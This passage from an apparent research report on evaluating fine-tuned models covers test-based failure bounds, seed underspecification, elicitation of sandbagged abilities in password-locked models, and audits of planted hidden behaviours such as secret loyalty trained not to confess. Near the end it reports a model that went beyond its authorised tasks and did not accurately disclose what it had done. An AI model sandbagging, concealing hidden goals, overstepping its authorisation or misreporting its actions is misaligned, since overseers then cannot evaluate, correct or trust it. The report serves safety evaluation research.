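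The first and third claims were not both true of the safety classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained. The researchers also tested a much larger model, with eight billion parameters, which they prompted but did not train. On familiar prompts it scored between 76.8% and 78.9%, about level with the weakest classifiers and below the rest. But it raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 27% or more for every classifier. A developer who chose by scores on familiar prompts would have picked a classifier that raised far more false alarms.

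### How much a clean result rules out

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent prompts is (1 − p)^1000. At p = 0.3%, this is about 5%, so an evaluator who sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an assistant that answers a million requests a day would still fail 3,000 times a day. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million prompts.

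The bound only holds for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 1% of the test and 20% of real requests. The test then contains about ten of them, and no failures in ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Failures on dose questions alone could therefore affect about 5% of real requests. If the test contains no dose questions, it gives no bound for them. It also gives no bound for hidden triggers it doesn't include, such as the coding cues that set off misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' models, which had passed standard tests. Nor does the bound apply when someone tries hundreds of phrasings to get a harmful answer, because those prompts aren't drawn at random.

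The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure and that the prompts are independent. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions may provide little more information than the 50 questions alone, for which the bound is about 6%.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise research on emergent misalignment for relying on a small set of questions. They point out that the reported rates depend on which questions, judge and thresholds the researchers use, and that the tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. Sampling more answers to the same few questions gives a more precise rate for those questions, but it doesn't solve these problems.

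### Underspecification

Even a very large test may fail to distinguish models that will behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data. In this report's terms, the training objective leaves these models tied, and arbitrary details such as the random seed can decide which one training returns.

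D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted which classifiers would do better on the pixelated ones.

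Starting from the same pretrained model didn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from one checkpoint, and the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. But on photographs of objects in unusual settings, the spread for the first 50 classifiers was only about twice as large as on ordinary photographs.

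They found a similar pattern in BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

Repeated runs can help find the cause of a failure. If the training data favour the wrong behaviour, all runs should learn roughly the same fault. If the data leave the behaviour open, runs with different seeds may give different results on a stress test, which is designed to probe one particular behaviour. But the data may leave the behaviour open even when runs agree, because the runs may all have started from the same point, as in the earlier model with two weights.

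### Seeds in language models

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) ran a much larger experiment, pretraining 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seed, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

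On new questions of this kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing a model by its pretraining loss wouldn't have helped, since only two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

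Models that scored higher on familiar questions also tended to score higher on mixed ones (a correlation of 0.51). So part of the spread in scores on mixed questions reflects how well the models learned the task, rather than differences between equally good solutions. The world of cities is also much simpler than human language.

Yang and Park found that the cause was largely the models' internal representations of the cities. When they trained two poor models to match a good model's internal states, accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning reached 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs on the pretraining text left accuracy at about 7%. Two base models can therefore behave very similarly before fine-tuning but generalise differently afterwards.

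Copying internal states also worked in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. In the 160-million-parameter model, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a model trained to match its own earlier states. Yet *PolyPythias* (2025) had compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models and found highly consistent training dynamics across seeds.

The fine-tuning seed can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a harmfulness score for a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model using LoRA. Two of three runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, a larger difference than any change to the data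 or training recipe had made.

Evaluating one model therefore provides little evidence about the recipe that produced it. If five runs all turn out well, up to 45% of further runs could still turn out badly, at the same 95% confidence as before. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 good runs in a row. This matters more to a company that retrains every month and assumes the old results still apply than to one that tests and releases a single model.

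Models that do the task equally well can also behave differently depending on when training stopped. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model fine-tuned on insecure code had learned the task after 8 steps and remained aligned, but by step 40 it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement at an equal or lower training loss, but the early checkpoint may have had a higher loss without scoring worse on the task.

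### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Evaluators also use fine-tuning for elicitation, which means training a model on a task and testing it again to find out what it can do. Ordinary prompts may not bring out a dangerous capability, perhaps because the model underperforms on tests, which is called sandbagging. If the score rises after training, that training could reach the capability. If the score stays low, the evaluators have learned only that this hypothesis class, data and optimiser did not reach it.

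In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation on models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations were less effective, even in large numbers. When the demonstrations came from a weaker Llama model, the locked models did better than that model but often remained far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that this result weakens the evidence from tests of Claude 3, in which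 Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Reinforcement learning often worked without good demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at it, because there were few successes to reinforce. In a toy task, models that had learned the password from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

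The choice of training task matters as well. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little. This fits a later experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and others, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging did not.

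But the same training sometimes also improved honest models. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of five models correctly. A higher score can mean that training uncovered an ability or taught the model something new, such as the answer format. Evaluators could run the same training on a similar model known to be honest and compare the two gains, though one comparison would be weak evidence because results vary so much between models.

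The hypothesis class and the optimiser also affect what an elicitation test finds. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Mistral models with hidden abilities. On one password-locked model, average accuracy was 39% after LoRA and 28% after full fine-tuning, with large differences between trials. Putting five examples in the prompt gave 58% without training. On a version of the model whose abilities had been suppressed by a different method, full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA.

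Full fine-tuning's hypothesis class contains LoRA's, so too small a class can't explain why full fine-tuning reached lower accuracy than LoRA on the password-locked model. An evaluator who had tried only full fine-tuning would have reported about half the accuracy that a simple prompt could produce.

### Do planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

Researchers can check an elicitation or auditing method by trying it on a *model organism*, a model in which they have planted a behaviour. The check is useful only if the method works about as well on behaviours that models acquire in ordinary training.

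Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason for doubt. They studied 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs about baking and models trained on risky financial advice. For each one, they followed three steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the internal states at the first five tokens.
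2. They averaged the difference between the two models' states at each position.
3. They translated this difference into words, or added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's states while it wrote.

The difference revealed the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues added the difference to the model trained on financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

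Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. All examples in a narrow dataset share a topic, so a model can lower its training loss by shifting towards that topic on every input. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. A tool that succeeds on these models may therefore be detecting narrow training in general, and might find nothing in a model that learned the same behaviour from a small part of a varied dataset.

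Adapters are a further concern because they can leave marks of their own, such as intruder dimensions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 LoRA to make 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in some models using documents that described it, and in others using chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, and had an automated investigator make ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour.

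The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of its attempts with the best tool, which has another model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. The success rate was over 80% on models trained on documents, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on transcripts. Tools that examine a model's internal states helped with some of the document models but hardly at all with the transcript models.

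Sheshadri and colleagues used the same kind of adapter to plant all the behaviours, so the hypothesis class can't explain this difference. Half of the transcript data was ordinary conversations, which may have hidden the traces that Minder and colleagues found. The benchmark includes no models trained with full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that would have made the behaviours easier or harder to detect.

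Two models can also show a planted behaviour equally often but differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that each showed their planted behaviour, a set of false beliefs about baking, in about 71% of tests. In ordinary conversation, one responded normally and the other kept repeating itself. An auditor could easily tell that something was wrong with the second model without learning anything about its beliefs.

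Planted behaviours could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password is a very simple condition, and that a real model's hidden abilities may be less prominent and harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning, as they might with a model that decided to underperform. An auditing tool's 58% success rate on planted behaviours is therefore not an estimate of its success rate on natural ones. Planted behaviours are more useful for comparing tools and for showing that a tool can fail.

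Researchers can make the comparison more realistic by adding the unusual examples to a model's original training instead of fine-tuning on them afterwards. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose full training data are public, and concludes that how well researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on how it was trained. The trained behaviours are harmless, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, so the experiment still doesn't cover behaviour that a model learns because training happened to reward it.

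### A natural mismatch without a known cause

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI therefore found a mismatch with intended behaviour that a test of task completion alone would have missed.

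These reports don't identify which gap caused the mismatch, and OpenAI said it would investigate. The reward may have favoured finished tasks even when the model should have stopped to ask, which would be a specification gap. The training tasks may also have rarely required permission, leaving the model's behaviour in such cases undetermined. Or the objective may have been right and training may have fallen short of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. That would be a sensible remedy for either of the first two causes, so it doesn't show which one OpenAI suspects.

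### What a report on a fine-tuned model should state

Readers can judge a claim about a fine-tuned model much better if the developers report five things:

- The hypothesis class, meaning the exact base model and which parameters could change. For LoRA this includes the rank, the scaling and the layers with adapters. The report should also give the optimiser, the learning rates tried and the stopping rule, because these help determine which member of the class training reaches.
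- The data mix in training, in testing and, as far as anyone knows, in use. Alderete and colleagues found that their training data repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts, which helped to raise the share of unsafe examples to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the test. They suggest that this may have contributed to the false alarms. They also removed test prompts that appeared in the training data.
- A capacity sweep, which repeats training with several ranks or numbers of trainable layers and tunes the learning rate for each. Every setting needs several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per condition to establish, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Developers should also fix in advance how small a difference counts as equivalence, as Alderete and colleagues did.
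- Results by context, with the number of prompts in each. When Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, models with similar overall rates had very different profiles. Useful contexts include unfamiliar prompts, prompts that resemble the training data, and pairs that differ in one important respect, such as a question about shooting a person and one about shooting a photo. To bound the failure rate at 1% in each of 20 contexts takes about 300 prompts per context without a failure, or about 600 if all 20 bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence.
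- The diversity of outputs compared with the base model's. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so developers should also count the distinct ones and, for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, report the distance from the target together with the β they used.
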